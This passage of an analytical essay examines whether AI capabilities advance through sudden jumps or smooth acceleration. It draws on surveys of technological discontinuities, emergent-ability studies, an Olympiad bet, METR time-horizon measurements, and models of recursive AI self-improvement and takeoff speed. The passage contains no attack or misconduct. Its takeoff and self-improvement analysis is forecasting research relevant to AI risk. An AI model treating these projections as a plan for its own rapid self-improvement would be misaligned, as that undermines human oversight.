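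AI Impacts' survey therefore does not support the phrase it used in 2018. A large jump at a particular level of ability is unlikely, but a chance of roughly one in ten is not extremely low when the result could be one group dominating the world. People who confidently predict a jump still bear the burden of proof, though it is lighter than it seemed in 2018.

### What ships and bridges can tell anyone about AI

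Bensinger and Yudkowsky objected to using other technologies as evidence about AI, and their objection would apply even if someone measured the base rate of discontinuities perfectly. In the 2021 discussion, Bensinger asked the others to imagine that an undiscovered algorithm could reason about science as well as a person without much computing power. Whether such an algorithm exists is a fact about the physical world, and he saw no reason why its existence should make sudden changes in the size of ships more common. Yudkowsky strongly agreed. He compared the survey to a study by someone at the dawn of humanity of how high different species fly, done to estimate the chance that one of them will leave the atmosphere.

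Shulman answered that the survey is evidence about how useful ideas are distributed. In computer science, as in other fields, when thousands or millions of people work on a technology, their contributions have mostly been small and numerous enough to average out into a steady trend. Richard Ngo thought the record also reflects how competitive innovation is. Ajeya Cotra added that nobody was using bridges to predict how powerful AI would eventually become, since Christiano and colleagues already agreed that its effects would be enormous.

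Bensinger is right that data on ships cannot settle whether his algorithm exists. But for the algorithm to cause a jump, researchers would also have to miss it, and every useful but weaker version of it, until someone built a system that was already very powerful. How often valuable improvements go unnoticed for that long depends on people and industries, so the history of other technologies is relevant. That evidence is still indirect, and a careful study of progress within AI should outweigh it. The survey included only two AI trends, chess programs up to 2018 and image recognition from 2010 to 2012. Neither contained a jump of ten years' progress, and Grace thought two trends were too few to show whether AI is typical.

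## Whether AI abilities have improved without jumps

Chess is the more informative of the survey's two AI trends. AI Impacts used the best program's rating at the end of each year from 1984 to 2018, a period long enough to establish a rate of progress. Chess programs have improved steadily since then. *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026), by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, compares versions of Stockfish, a free chess program, that all played the same opponent on the same hardware. Stockfish gained about 50 rating points a year from 2013 to 2026, with no sign of acceleration. But people still do nearly all the work on Stockfish, so its progress is weak evidence about the methods behind modern AI.

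The evidence from AlexNet is thinner because the image-recognition contest it won was only in its third year, so the researchers had to estimate the earlier rate of progress from two results. The winners' error rate had fallen from about 28 percent to about 26 percent, and AlexNet cut it to about 16 percent. This was roughly four years of progress in one, which puts AlexNet about three years ahead of the trend. Nearly everyone in the field adopted its methods within a few years, so an advance can change a whole field even if it falls far short of the survey's ten-year threshold.

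AlphaGo and AlphaFold 2 are better candidates for jumps. In his Astral Codex Ten article, Scott Alexander accepted that both were discontinuous improvements on earlier programs. In the comments, Gwern, an essayist who writes about AI, added that progress had stalled among earlier Go programs, which chose their moves by simulating many games. Programs that used only this method still could not approach human champions in 2021. A smooth line drawn from those programs to AlphaGo would therefore hide a change of method. AlphaFold 2 did have a useful precursor. DeepMind's first AlphaFold had won the same protein-folding contest two years earlier, though with much less accurate predictions.

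Christiano attributed jumps like the one in Go to a lack of earlier investment, so they should become much rarer once companies spend trillions of dollars on AI. Companies have since begun spending on that scale, so progress after 2021 is a fairer test of his view than Go was.

### GPT-3 and the trend in prediction error

GPT-3 was harder to classify because its error fell at about the expected rate, but its abilities surprised people. A language model learns by predicting the next word of a text, and perplexity measures how unsure it is. At a perplexity of 20, the model is on average as unsure as someone choosing among 20 equally likely words. In the comments on Alexander's article, Matthew Barnett posted a graph showing that the GPT models had mostly continued the earlier trend in perplexity on the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of English text.

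Gwern's first reply was that progress with any one method follows an S-shaped curve, so the overall trend continues only if someone finds a new method before the old one flattens. GPT-3 was important because it showed that models kept improving as they got larger, an idea most experts had dismissed. Alexander thought Gwern's point was good but not really an objection to Christiano, who had claimed only that progress would be gradual and predictable. It is still a useful warning to anyone who extrapolates, because a trend that depends on new methods can stop.

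The second and more damaging reply was that the perplexity figures did not indicate which abilities a model would have. Gwern wrote that there was no obvious reason why a model with an error of 0.80 on a related measure should be useful when one at 0.90 was largely useless. OpenAI's researchers might have had faith in larger models, but in 2015 they could not have said that interesting behavior would begin at around a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and become impressive at around a hundred billion. Alexander wrote that Barnett's graph suggested AI would reach a perplexity of 0.62 in about 2027, but that nobody could use it to say when AI would be able to invent superweapons.

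Gwern was right that the error trend is a poor guide to abilities, but this does not show that the abilities jumped. Identifying a jump requires an earlier trend in the same ability, and nobody had recorded one for most of what GPT-3 could do. GPT-2, released the year before, could already answer questions and translate a little, but badly. The exchange supports Christiano on the smooth trend in error, but few people care about error directly, and it does not settle whether the abilities they do care about also improved smoothly.

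### Whether "emergent" abilities come from the choice of score

In 2022 Jason Wei, then at Google, and colleagues described many cases like the one Gwern had in mind. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. For example, small versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero at adding three-digit numbers, but scores rose steeply once the model was large enough.

Rylan Schaeffer and two colleagues at Stanford answered in 2023 that the suddenness often came from the scoring. If a model gets each digit right with probability p, and its mistakes are independent, it gets an entire n-digit answer right with probability pⁿ. For ten-digit answers, four successive models that get each digit right 50, 80, 90 and 95 percent of the time would get the whole answer right 0.1, 11, 35 and 60 percent of the time. The score for whole answers starts near zero and then rises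 rapidly, even though accuracy per digit improves steadily.

Schaeffer and colleagues rescored GPT-3's arithmetic by how many characters were wrong, and the sudden rise in its scores largely disappeared. They found that more than 90% of the apparently emergent abilities in a large public collection of tests had been scored in one of two ways that gave no partial credit. They also made ordinary image-recognition networks appear to gain an ability suddenly by choosing a strict enough score.

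However, the strict score is sometimes the right one. A bank transfer to an account number with nine correct digits out of ten is useless. In such cases, the AI's usefulness to the person paying for the work does rise abruptly, and a gentler score only makes the rise easier to foresee. Some abilities may also have real thresholds. In 2024, Zhengxiao Du and colleagues compared models by their prediction error instead of their size and found that, even with smoother scores, some abilities stayed at the level of guessing until the error fell below a certain point.

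Neither side's graphs show how sudden these changes were in time, because they plot results against model size or prediction error. One model on these graphs is often several times the size of its neighbor. At the leading edge, developers may take a year or more to make a step that large, and can release other models in the meantime. An ability that looks emergent on such a graph might therefore develop over a year or two of product releases. Schaeffer's argument removes much of the evidence for jumps in what models can do, but a forecaster still has to know in advance which gradual score to watch.

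### The Olympiad bet

Christiano and Yudkowsky avoided this problem by betting on a contest that other people had designed and would grade. Christiano set out the final terms in a LessWrong post in February 2022. The main question was whether, in any year from 2022 to 2025, an AI built before that year's International Mathematical Olympiad would be able to win gold under the contest's time limits. After looking up past problems and medal thresholds, Christiano raised his estimate to 8 percent, while Yudkowsky's was at least 16 percent.

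He also gave less than a 4 percent chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem in one of those years. To prevent arguments, he defined the hardest problem as number 6, with two exceptions. It would be number 3 if number 6 was geometry, or if number 6 was algebra and number 3 was combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arrangement.

The two men bet for credit rather than money. A gold medal was at least twice as likely on Yudkowsky's view as on Christiano's, so it would count as one bit of evidence for Yudkowsky (log₂(16/8) = 1). Christiano wrote that losing might raise the probability he gave to a fast takeoff from 30 to 50 percent. Doubling the odds of 30 to 70 gives about 46 percent, so the change he described was close to what one bit would justify.

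In July 2025, several AI models solved five of the six problems. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reports that this shocked mathematicians, few of whom had expected it so soon. Five full solutions are worth 35 of the 42 points, exactly the gold threshold that year, so Yudkowsky won the main part. Christiano was narrowly right about the other part, because the medal-winning systems failed to solve number 6, which was combinatorics and therefore the hardest problem under his rule. DeepMind's system had solved number 6 in 2024, but that year it was algebra and number 3 was combinatorics, so number 3 counted as the hardest, and the system had failed to solve it.

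The gold medal is weak evidence for jumps, since the silver-medal system of 2024 had scored 28 points, one short of gold. Now that we know how AI progressed to gold, Christiano's plan to move his estimate so far towards a fast takeoff seems to concede too much to Yudkowsky.

### METR's time horizons

The Olympiad is one contest a year in one subject. METR has kept a broader record since 2025, when its researchers introduced the time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). A model's time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that it completes half the time. The researchers hired experts to do a range of tasks, mostly in software, and timed them. Then they gave the same tasks to AI agents and fitted a curve of this form for each model:

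chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t/h)ᵇ)

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the model's time horizon, and b sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance of success is one half. The horizon measures human working time, and the AI is usually several times faster than a person on tasks it can do. The one-half chance describes tasks of that length as a group, and success rates on individual tasks vary. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

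A simple model shows how steady improvement can produce rapid growth in this measure. If a job consists of independent steps and an AI gets each one right 99 percent of the time, it finishes about half the jobs with 69 steps. If its error rate falls to 0.5 percent, it finishes about half the jobs with 138 steps. In this model, halving the error rate doubles the horizon. The model is only rough because real agents can notice and correct their mistakes.

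The horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and the researchers found that it had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Growth then sped up. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, calculated separate doubling times for 2024 and 2025 up to August. By November 2026, public models had reached horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, put the doubling time at about 3.6 months.

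| Period | Doubling time | Growth in a year | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 to early 2025 | about 7 months | 3.3-fold | *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* |
| 2024 | about 185 days | 3.9-fold | Greenblatt |
| January to August 2025 | about 135 days | 6.5-fold | Greenblatt |
| Estimate of November 2026 | about 3.6 months | 10-fold | Kinniment and colleagues |

Greenblatt's article describes a jump that he had thought possible but that did not happen. He had seen reasonable arguments for very fast progress in 2025, which might have brought an eight-hour horizon by August. Companies were greatly increasing their use of reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and is rewarded for success, and several were training models much larger than GPT-4. Both efforts went ahead, and progress became somewhat faster, with no very large jumps. This is the kind of case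 Christiano's argument needed, because companies put a great deal of money into a method that had only recently started to work, and the gains were gradual.

### How far the measurements can be trusted

METR has changed its tasks over time, so its figures do not form one continuous record. Early in 2026 it published a revised set that added longer tasks and removed flawed ones. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay about that revision, put the new rate at about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024. It also predicted that the pace would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of computing budgets. METR's November 2026 estimate was still about tenfold a year, so the slowdown had not yet appeared.

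The revised set was also too easy for the best models. METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable on it, and the November 2026 update used harder tasks again. Combining figures from different sets can mislead. Claude Opus 4.6, a model from February 2026, had a horizon of about 12 hours on the old tasks. Comparing that with the 27 hours measured in November gives a doubling time of nearly eight months, more than twice METR's estimate. Either the February figure was too high or 27 hours on the new tasks represents more ability than 27 hours on the old ones.

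Others have checked whether the measure itself creates the apparent acceleration. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed the results of 26 AIs on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises evenly with the logarithm of human time. Tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A model that improved steadily could appear to jump through the first range. This may have exaggerated progress before 2025, but it cannot explain the faster growth since March 2025, because the best models had already passed 30 minutes by then.

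The human times are uncertain too. METR had treated each one as exact, even where few people had finished the task or researchers had only estimated how long it would take. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, accounted for this uncertainty and found that doubling times changed by less than 10 percent in every variation. A systematic error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The check did not test whether METR had given the harder tasks to stronger experts, which could bias the results. Apart from that, the faster growth looks more reliable than any particular estimate of a horizon in hours.

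### Telling a bend from a jump

METR's record mostly looks like a bend, in which the pace changes but each model improves moderately on the last, rather than a jump by one model far above the trend. At the earlier pace of one doubling every seven months, a horizon of one hour in March 2025 would have become about seven hours by November 2026. Models instead reached 27 hours by then, about 13 months ahead of the old trend, allowing for the change of tasks. They got there through releases with horizons of roughly two, five and twelve hours.

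The survey's threshold for even a moderate jump, ten years of progress at the old pace, is too high to be of much use here. It amounts to about 17 doublings, so the model released after one with a one-hour horizon would have needed a horizon of around 145,000 hours, or some 70 years of full-time work. A more sensible threshold would be one year of progress, which at the old pace requires only a 3.3-fold gain over the trend's prediction.

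Claude Opus 4.6 came closest to a visible break in the published figures. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) describes predicting in January that the longest horizon would be about 24 hours at the end of the year. Opus 4.5, then the leading model, had a horizon of about five hours, and Opus 4.6 reached about twelve only two and a half months later. At the old pace this gain would have taken nearly nine months, so Opus 4.6 was about six months ahead of that trend and about three months ahead of the faster trend of 2025.

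Even that much is doubtful, because the 95 percent confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. The low end would put the model about two months behind the old trend, and the high end almost two years ahead. As Understanding AI explained, METR can tell how good a model is only if the model fails some tasks, and Opus 4.6 had solved some of the hardest ones. The model's apparent leap in February also looked much less exceptional by November, when METR reported 27 hours, though on different tasks. That was close to Cotra's January forecast, which she had thought in March was already much too conservative.

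The other candidate for a jump is Claude Mythos, which Anthropic previewed in the spring of 2026. METR added its warning about time horizons above 16 hours on the day it published a result for an early version of Mythos, so time horizons were least reliable when a jump might have occurred. The argument over Mythos has relied instead on a graph in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which covers how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

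In November, the LessWrong commenter dprkay (2026, *dprkay's Shortform*) drew several new versions of the graph, including one without trend lines and one limited to public models. Beforehand, dprkay had guessed that Mythos brought a substantial jump, followed by a moderate acceleration as Anthropic used it internally. METR had argued against the possibility of a jump without acceleration, but dprkay found that the scores also fitted a jump combined with a slope 1.63 times as steep as before. Part of any jump may be due to model size, since Mythos replaced the Opus line as Anthropic's largest family of models.

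The graph has too few models for anyone to tell these explanations apart with much confidence. The possible jump is also small in calendar time. Scores on METR's graph have recently risen by about 29 points a year, so even a ten-point jump would equal only about four months of progress at that rate.

### Tests and ordinary work

METR's tasks are well defined and computers can mark them, whereas Christiano's claim concerns usefulness, which can differ widely from performance on such tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's November update also included tasks that require judgment. Models designed new tests of AI, but METR's researchers did not consider any of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

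Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared the benchmark trend with figures from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI. He looked at the length of task that models complete 80 percent of the time. Estimates based on METR's measure were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. OpenAI's figure also grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the benchmark trend implied.

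Naam presents this as a reason to distrust forecasts of imminent superintelligence. It also suggests that the bend is steepest in work that a computer can check. Ordinary research work shows slower growth and no sign of a leap, which favors Christiano's view. But models still do better on clean tasks than their contribution at work would suggest, and anything that suddenly closed this gap could quickly make AI much more useful.

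### Thirty-two famous problems in six months

The most abrupt change on record is in mathematics. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and counted how many of the top 100 problems had been resolved by mathematicians or AI. In the six months up to early December 2026, 32 were resolved, more than in the entire period from 1992 to 2025. No earlier year had seen more than four.

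The earlier total was at most 31 problems in 34 years, or about 0.9 a year. At that rate, 32 more would have taken at least 35 years, but they took half a year. If the 32 are counted as one event, the years-of-progress measure puts them at least 34 years ahead of schedule, which AI Impacts would call a moderate jump. But each problem on its own is worth little more than a year of earlier progress, far below the ten-year threshold.

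Publication dates are a bad way to choose between these answers. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) describes how OpenAI released papers on 372 open problems on 6 October 2026, with full solutions to 63 percent of them. Solutions to about a dozen problems from djbinder's list would be enough for a ten-year jump if they were published on one day, but not if they were spread over a month. OpenAI chose the date, and it could have published the results one by one, since each had taken about three hours of ordinary computing on average.

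It makes more sense to count by the ability that produced the results. If one model could solve dozens of famous problems when the model before it could solve none, the cluster is a single jump. If several models each solved more than the last, it is a bend in the trend. The best test would be to give successive models the same problems with the same amount of computing. OpenAI's October results came from about 4,000 attempted problems, which would make a good test set. In August, the newsletter writer thezvi wrote in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* that it was unclear how big a jump Astra was over the leading models before it.

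The available evidence favors a very sharp bend. The cluster involved more than one company, and the successes built up over several months. In its August review of discoveries, METR had already judged that mathematics was probably accelerating. It looked at five established lists of open problems and found that people had used AI to solve two problems and part of a third in 2026. The first was the Jacobian conjecture, a question about polynomial equations. Mathematicians had previously solved just under two problems a year from one of those lists, Ben Green's 100 problems.

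Records of smaller problems are harder to interpret. Paul Erdős left hundreds of open questions, and Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that 111 of them changed from "open" to "solved" on the main website between the start of 2024 and August 2025. Some had been solved years earlier without anyone noticing. METR found that solutions had also become more frequent in 2024, before AI was doing much of this work, and could not explain why.

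A steady rise in ability can produce this pattern. The world's best mathematicians had tried and failed to solve the problems on djbinder's list, so many of them may be only slightly too hard for humans. An AI that improves gradually will solve almost none until it passes the best mathematicians, and then a great many. This is like Hanson's plateau, nearly all of which floods when the sea rises slightly more. Companies can also run the same model on thousands of problems at once, so the count reflects a sudden increase in effort as well as greater ability. The rate has risen about seventyfold, which is similar to what happened to the land speed record when jet-powered cars arrived.

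At the new rate of 32 every six months, the problems still open on this fixed list would run out within about a year. The mathematician Tao (2026) wrote in September that people were mining good open problems like a non-renewable resource. Anyone can invent new problems, but very few of them lead to further insights. If the count falls in 2027, that might only mean that mathematicians are running out of famous problems.

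The most famous result in the cluster came after a weaker one, as Christiano's argument requires. The Riemann hypothesis states that all the important zeros of a certain function, which govern how the prime numbers are spaced, lie on the center line of a vertical strip. Until October 2026, nobody had ruled out zeros in any part of the strip except a narrowing sliver at the edge. One of the papers that OpenAI released on 6 October ruled them out in an eighth of the strip on each side. The mathematician Frank Calegari, whom Leech and colleagues quote, called this an intermediate result that "no one ever imagined would be proved" without the full hypothesis. About six weeks later, on 20 November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released a proof of the full hypothesis, found with the company's Claude models.

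## Self-improvement as a source of speed without a jump

An AI that finds a better way of training AI can make its successor better at finding the next one. Both Yudkowsky and Christiano expected this feedback loop to make takeoff fast. Yudkowsky thought it would put one system far ahead of the rest of the world. Christiano thought it would start weakly, while people still did most of the research, and speed up without a sudden jump.

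### AI that is mediocre at improving AI

Christiano applied his argument about precursors to self-improvement, arguing that someone will have an AI that is mediocre at improving AI before anyone has one that is great at it. In 2021, he told Yudkowsky that people could measure how well an AI makes further AI progress without human help, just as they measure its performance on other tasks. He expected that performance to rise continuously too.

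He also argued that when AI takes over the research, it will at first improve at about the pace people had set, because an AI that could go much faster would have taken over sooner. Suppose human researchers double the efficiency of AI software every year. Once AI does as much research as all of them together, the next doubling takes about six months. An AI that could double the efficiency in a day would do about 365 times as much research as the humans. If research ability rises gradually, earlier systems would have done a hundred times as much as the humans, and still earlier ones ten times as much, so research would already have been speeding up at each stage.

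One critic replied that designing AI may be a fairly narrow task, and that progress on narrow tasks tends to come in bursts. The critic added that only the last step, from nearly human to clearly superhuman, may matter for humanity's future, and that developers were far from making full use of their hardware. The critic thought any two of these would be enough for a fast takeoff with little warning. The point about narrowness is a good one, because it means that AI could transform AI research while most other work continues much as before. AI would still be mediocre at AI research before becoming good at it.

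### The chain reaction at 0.999 and 1.001

Yudkowsky answered with a nuclear chain reaction, in which neutrons split atoms and release more neutrons. Call the average number of new neutrons that each one leads to k. When k is 0.999 the reaction dies out, and when k is 1.001 it grows, although the two numbers differ by only 0.2 percent. After 10,000 steps:

0.999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.000045

1.001¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 22,000

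If both reactions start with a million neutrons, the first has about 45 left and the second has about 22 billion. In the same way, an AI just below the threshold might find a few improvements and then run out, while a slightly better one kept finding more. The mediocre AI would exist, as Christiano says, but it would be hard to predict from it what its successor could do.

The analogy is right about the threshold but doesn't determine the speed, which depends on how long each step takes. If a step takes a minute, 10,000 steps take a week. If each step requires a month of training a new model, they take more than 800 years, and at k = 1.001 even the first doubling takes 58 years. The first reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942, ran at a k of about 1.0006. Doubling at that rate requires about 1,155 steps, but the reactor's output doubled every two minutes because a step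 took about a tenth of a second on average. An AI's steps might be short if it improves itself by rewriting its code, but they are long if it has to train a successor.

A reactor below the threshold can still multiply neutrons that are steadily supplied from outside. Each outside neutron leads to k more, which lead to k² more, and so on, for a total of 1/(1 − k). This doubles the source's output at k = 0.5 and multiplies it by ten at 0.9 and by a hundred at 0.99. Fermi's team used the rising neutron count to predict when the reactor would become self-sustaining. Human researchers are like the outside source, since they keep supplying ideas whether or not AI could continue alone. AI that is still below the threshold can therefore speed up research a great deal.

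This answers Yudkowsky's point about hints, but the middle stage could still be short. If k starts at 0.5 and rises by 0.1 every year, the multiplier goes from 2 to 10 over four years, and the reaction sustains itself in the fifth. If k rises by 0.1 every week, this takes five weeks. Some defenders of Christiano's picture also deny that k = 1 is a special point for AI. They expect AI research to pass it, with increasing returns to scale, well before takeoff.

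The middle stage can last years, then, only if AI's ability to do research rises slowly. Suppose AI contributes a tenth as much to AI research as people do, and its contribution doubles every year. Without any feedback, AI would take 6.6 years to reach ten times the human contribution. If its contribution doubled every month, it would take less than seven months. Christiano's view also requires the feedback to be too weak to make later doublings take only days, which depends on how quickly good ideas run out.

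### Returns to research

Economists describe how quickly ideas run out with a parameter called r. Let A be the level of AI software, meaning how much useful work AI can do on a fixed set of chips, and let I be all the research done so far. The simple model is:

A = Iʳ

Each doubling of total research therefore doubles the software r times. If AI does all the research and the chips stay the same, new research per day is proportional to A. The growth rate of A is then proportional to A^(1 − 1/r), so each doubling of A takes 2^−(1 − 1/r) times as long as the one before. This factor is 2 at r = 0.5, 1 at r = 1, and about 0.71 at r = 2. The table assumes the first doubling takes a year.

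| r | Each doubling takes | Length of fifth doubling | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | twice as long as the last | 16 years | about 1,000 years |
| 1 | as long as the last | 12 months | 10 years |
| 1.2 | 0.89 times as long | 7.6 months | 6.3 years |
| 2 | 0.71 times as long | 3 months | 3.3 years |

When r is above 1, the doublings shorten so quickly that the formula gives infinite software after a finite time, about 41 months at r = 2. Real software would reach some limit first. At r = 2, A is 2 times its starting level after one year, 6 times after two, 68 times after three, and about 1,800 times four months after that. The curve has no jump, but someone who checked once a year would have very little time to respond at the end.

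An r above 1 does not by itself make takeoff fast, either. At r = 1.2, the first thousandfold improvement takes more than six years if the first doubling takes a year, but about six months if the first doubling takes a month. In Christiano's illustration, research productivity doubles in six months and then again in three, which speeds up more sharply than this model allows at any finite r. Either he was using round numbers or he was assuming that something else, such as more chips, would add to the speed.

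The model leaves out experiments, among other things. Researchers need chips to test their ideas, so a hundred times as many AI researchers sharing the same chips won't make a hundred times as much progress. Suppose doubling the research labor multiplies progress by only 2^α. Growth then accelerates only if r is greater than 1/α. If α is 0.5, r must be above 2, so at r = 1.2 growth slows. More efficient software partly makes up for this by reducing the compute each experiment needs. New chips also help, but companies need years to build the factories and power supplies.

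AI also takes over research gradually. If AI does a share f of the work almost instantly and people do the rest at their old speed, research goes 1/(1 − f) times as fast, which is twice as fast at 50 percent and ten times as fast at 90 percent. This supports Christiano's view, because research speeds up long before AI does everything. It also partly supports Yudkowsky's, because the last few tasks left to people limit the speed of research as a whole, and going from 99 to 100 percent removes that limit completely.

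### Davidson's model of 2023

Davidson's compute-centric model, built at the charitable funder Open Philanthropy, was the fullest early account of a continuous but fast takeoff. It tracks effective compute, which is the computing power used for training multiplied by the efficiency of the software. A developer can double its effective compute by using twice as many chips or software that needs half as many.

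The model's inputs include the effective compute needed to train AI that could do every task, how much less is needed for AI that could do only some of them, and how fast spending grows and chips and software improve. As effective compute rises, AI can do a larger share of economic tasks, including research on chips and software. That research raises effective compute further, and investors spend more as AI becomes more valuable.

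Davidson measured takeoff from AI that could readily do 20 percent of economic tasks, weighted by value, to AI that could do all of them. His central guess was that the second kind of AI would need about 10,000 times as much effective compute as the first. Effective compute would have to grow about 21-fold a year to increase that much in three years, which would happen if spending, chips per dollar and software efficiency each grew about 2.8-fold a year. A three-year takeoff therefore doesn't require any single spectacular advance. Even assuming continuous progress, Davidson gave about a 15 percent chance that takeoff would last less than a year and about a 60 percent chance that it would last less than five.

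These times refer to what AI could do. How companies would actually use it also depends on managers, laws and other bottlenecks. The 10,000-fold gap is a guess, based partly on comparisons between animal and human brains, and the length of takeoff depends heavily on it. If effective compute still grew 21-fold a year, a tenfold gap would take about nine months to cross.

A more basic limitation is that Davidson's model assumes abilities rise smoothly with effective compute. It can therefore show that continuous progress could be extremely fast, but it can't count as evidence against a jump. The model also places all tasks on a single scale of difficulty. If AI research turns out to be among the easier tasks to automate, the feedback could become strong while AI does only a small part of other work.

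### The models of 2025 and 2026

In 2025, Davidson, by then at the research organization Forethought, and Tom Houlden modeled an explosion in software alone, starting when AI fully automates AI research and holding the stock of chips fixed. They used values of r from 0.4, where each doubling takes nearly three times as long as the last, to 3.6, where it takes about 60 percent as long. Their range therefore included both slowing and accelerating progress. They gave about a 60 percent chance that more than three years of AI progress would happen in less than one year, and about a 20 percent chance that more than ten years would.

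Researchers estimate r by dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research input. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, examined a bias in this method. Some improvements help large models much more than small ones, and companies have been training ever larger models. These improvements therefore look better than they would if the stock of chips stayed roughly fixed, as it would in a software explosion.

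Davidson illustrated the bias with invented numbers. Suppose a company's 2026 model uses 3 × 10²⁵ operations, and its 2025 methods would have needed 10²⁶ to do as well. Efficiency seems to have risen 3.3-fold, but if the company tested the new methods at the size of its 2025 model, it might find only a 2.5-fold gain. Davidson concluded that this overestimate is probably small in practice, because companies likely measure their progress every few months. But r, the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of research input, may be close enough to the threshold of 1 for small corrections to matter. If research input grew 2.5-fold over the same year, the correction in his example would lower r from 1.3 to exactly 1.

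The effect of a shortage of chips for experiments is harder to settle. In 2025, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu used data from four AI companies to estimate how easily extra research labor can replace computing power. One version of their analysis suggested that labor replaces it quite easily, but another, which accounted for the need for experiments to grow along with the best models, suggested that labor hardly replaces it at all. In METR's research *Notes*, Whitfill and Tom Cunningham discuss a 2026 paper on whether the feedback could be strong enough to sustain itself, and the 2025 study's data are consistent with either answer.

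In 2025 Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, built GATE, a model that connects investment in computing to automation and economic growth. Its later *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) is more useful for judging the feedback loop because it examines the recent record. It compares how well different curves, including straight lines and hyperbolas, predict results not used to fit them. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, brought a one-time gain followed by progress two to three times as fast. A new training method can evidently produce both a small jump and faster progress afterwards, even when AI did not do the research behind it.

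The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, put dates on the self-improvement loop. In its 2025 scenario, *AI 2027*, AI makes an AI company's research about one and a half times as fast in early 2026, four times as fast by March 2027 and fifty times as fast by that September. The scenario is continuous, but it moves from large gains in research speed to superintelligence within a year. The group's later model treats automating coding and automating research taste, the skill of choosing which experiments to run, as separate steps. In February 2026, METR's Thomas Kwa described a version with only eight parameters, which put 99 percent automation of AI research at around 2032. Forecasts built on the same basic loop can thus differ by five years on when AI research is automated.

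### Measuring the speed-up at Anthropic

In a 2023 talk at Anthropic, Davidson suggested how companies could tell whether AI was speeding up its own development. They could track the pace of software progress, test whether AI can complete hard research tasks alone, and measure how much it raises their employees' productivity. In 2026, METR looked for signs of this speedup at Anthropic.

EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports METR's analysis of Anthropic's results on a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable methods of calculation gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. The figure fell to 1.4 when METR included models from other companies, as Lorica (2026)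 notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. METR judged overall that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks at about twice the earlier pace.

METR's team was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the current acceleration. It tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to AI, though it thought other factors had probably played a larger part in late 2025. If the pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80 percent of the increase, progress without AI's help would be about 1.2 times as fast as before. But METR had no decisive evidence for the 80 percent, and Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's contribution. Some said in informal polls that AI was making them as much as twelve times as productive or fast, but METR gave these hurried answers little weight.

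A twelvefold personal speed-up, even if real, could be compatible with a twofold speed-up in the company's progress. Anthropic reported in 2026 that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as before AI. Kwa argues in *Notes* that this implies individual researchers had become more than twice as productive from coding agents alone. For example, if coding takes 57 percent of a researcher's time and becomes eight times as fast, the researcher finishes the whole job in half the time. METR also found that AI had not yet carried out major, high-impact training work on its own. Anthropic's AI was therefore still in the middle stage that Christiano described, where it sped up research without replacing the researchers.

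### OpenAI's prediction error

OpenAI's record of how well its models predict text shows a sharper change. Researchers call the measure pretraining loss or log-perplexity. It is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each correct next piece of text (Raschka 2026, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*). Lower is better, and perplexity is e raised to this average.

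*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) analyzed OpenAI's figures for 13 models since GPT-3.5, all measured on the same private sample of the company's own code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, which is 7.1 times as fast. The yearly improvement in perplexity rose from about 2 percent to about 14 percent. At the new rate, loss would fall by 0.117 in the nine months to November, which would have taken more than five years at the old rate. This progress came through several models, but even counted as a single event, it would put OpenAI less than five years ahead of its trend, below AI Impacts' ten-year threshold for a jump.

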